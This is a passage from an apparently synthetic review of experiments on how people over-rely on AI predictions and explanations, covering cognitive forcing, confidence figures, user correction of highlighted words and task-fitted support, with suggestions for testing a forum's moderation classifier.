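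The benefit of seeing reasons on both sides may also depend on how much people already know. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 56.7% of answers correctly with the reasons and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the solution, they judged 61.5% correctly with the reasons and 80.0% with the answer alone. They probably knew the solution in only a few cases, but moderators can usually judge a post for themselves, so they may resemble the people who did better without the reasons.

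The arguments against an answer didn't have to identify a real error. For one correctly solved integral, the language model listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. Each side's argument could also be up to 250 words long, which is a lot to read for every post in a queue. A word-relevance display could present both sides more briefly by highlighting evidence for both labels, but Bansal and colleagues found that this did not significantly improve accuracy.

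### Asking for the user's answer first

Making people commit to an answer before they see the prediction is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before accepting a prediction. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

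Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Participants in Wang and colleagues' news experiment also gave their own answer first, but the model's explanations still moved their answers away from the reference labels as often as towards them.

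Spillner and colleagues showed 283 people tables of data about university students and asked them to predict who would drop out. People answered, saw the prediction of a model that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and answered again. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each feature mattered, shown as highlighted table entries, a bar chart or written text.

People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the model's own 73%. When people disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent.

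Highlights nearly doubled the time people took over their final answer compared with no explanation, but didn't significantly change how often they switched answers. Written explanations took four times as long and made people much more likely to switch. Among people without experience of AI, those who read the written explanations switched almost as often when the model was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%).

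People also paid little attention to explanations that supported what they already thought. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option. Everyone shown it had already chosen the same answer as the model, and 87% of them didn't follow it. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it, but people generally took only about half as long to give their final answer when the model agreed with them. Highlights are therefore unlikely to correct a mistake that a moderator and a classifier share.

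This analysis left out the participants who saw the prediction immediately, so it can't show how much answering first reduced over-reliance. It does suggest that answering first has a drawback. People who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it, which protects them from bad advice but may also make them ignore good advice. The forum could test this by adding a group that answers first and comparing error rates and total time per post.

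### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure is quick to read, but the evidence that it reduces over-reliance is weak. In their summary of remedies, Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, based on one experiment. They also list explanations based on the importance of input features, such as word highlights, as having no effect.

Cohen and colleagues tested probabilities with another 100 students and the same kind of visual puzzles. Each group of 20 got a different kind of support, and in every group with AI help the model was right about six puzzles out of ten. Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw a probability for every possible answer did best, but the groups with AI help did not differ significantly from one another. The probabilities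 also got the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust.

The researchers then tried using the same probabilities to choose between the model's answer and the participant's. They took the model's answer when its top choice was much more probable than its second, and the participant's otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but they calculated that figure afterwards from existing answers, so the method needs a fresh trial. A forum could test the same idea by sending moderators only the posts for which the classifier's top two probabilities are close.

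Neither use of probabilities helps when a model is confidently wrong. On logic questions, Cohen and colleagues found that the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the prediction.

### Letting users correct the highlighted words

Moderators who see a classifier rely on a silly word may want to correct it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested how making such corrections affects people's opinion of a classifier. The classifier was a simple statistical model that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and the display highlighted the five most important words. The researchers had made the model treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history so that people would have something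 to correct.

People reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. One group gave no feedback to the model, another corrected its labels and rated its highlighted words, and a third also replaced the words with better ones. The model never changed, and its accuracy was 80% in every round, but the two groups that gave feedback had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly learned. Keeping the model fixed let the researchers separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better model.

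Correcting the words had no significant effect on trust, on how accurate people thought the model was, or on how relevant they found its words. The result was the same in an experiment with 144 crowd workers and in another with 94 students, who saw the rounds in varying order. In both experiments, people in all groups thought the model was becoming more accurate, even those who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect any change.

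Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the model's reasoning. Whatever the cause, the forum should measure a classifier's accuracy on a separate set of posts before and after each update, rather than rely on moderators' opinions of whether their corrections improved it.

The researchers contrast these results with an image task in which people who corrected boxes around faces thought the system had changed for the worse, compared with those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since a face is either in a box or not, while people can disagree about which five words are most relevant. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

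None of this shows whether correcting words reduces over-reliance. The passages were easy to classify, and the researchers excluded the few people who often failed to recognise the model's errors. The LIME experiments of 2016 showed that correcting words can improve some classifiers, but the effect on moderators' decisions was not tested here.

### Fitting the support to the task

The most impressive result for explanations comes from the third study by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten logic questions of the kind used in law school admission tests. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four wrongly, and each student saw its answers with one form of support:

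| Support | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the model alone, which scored 60%. Reading a flawed argument may have helped them find the flaw, because the questions were about arguments. Even so, they left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

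This is a large effect, but each group had only 20 people, all with a background in science or engineering. The paper gives identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, so one of them may be a copying error. Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit on law school questions in 2021, with an older model. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that work, and these again had much less effect than the new ones.

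On the visual puzzles, a language model's explanations brought no significant gain over the prediction alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit arguments better than they suit shapes, but the two studies also used different models, so the reason is unclear. They didn't test word highlights, so the same uncertainty applies there. Highlights might help with a long post that contains one decisive insult, but do little for a short post whose meaning depends on context. The forum can check this by including both kinds of post in its trial and analysing them separately.

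When the answer depends on outside facts, giving people the evidence may be more useful than explaining the prediction. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), most participants opened the source documents. People used this evidence to check the AI's verdicts whether the AI was right or wrong, and whether or not it seemed certain. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. An explanation can therefore save people time on checking, but if it is convincing and wrong, they may never open the document that shows the error.
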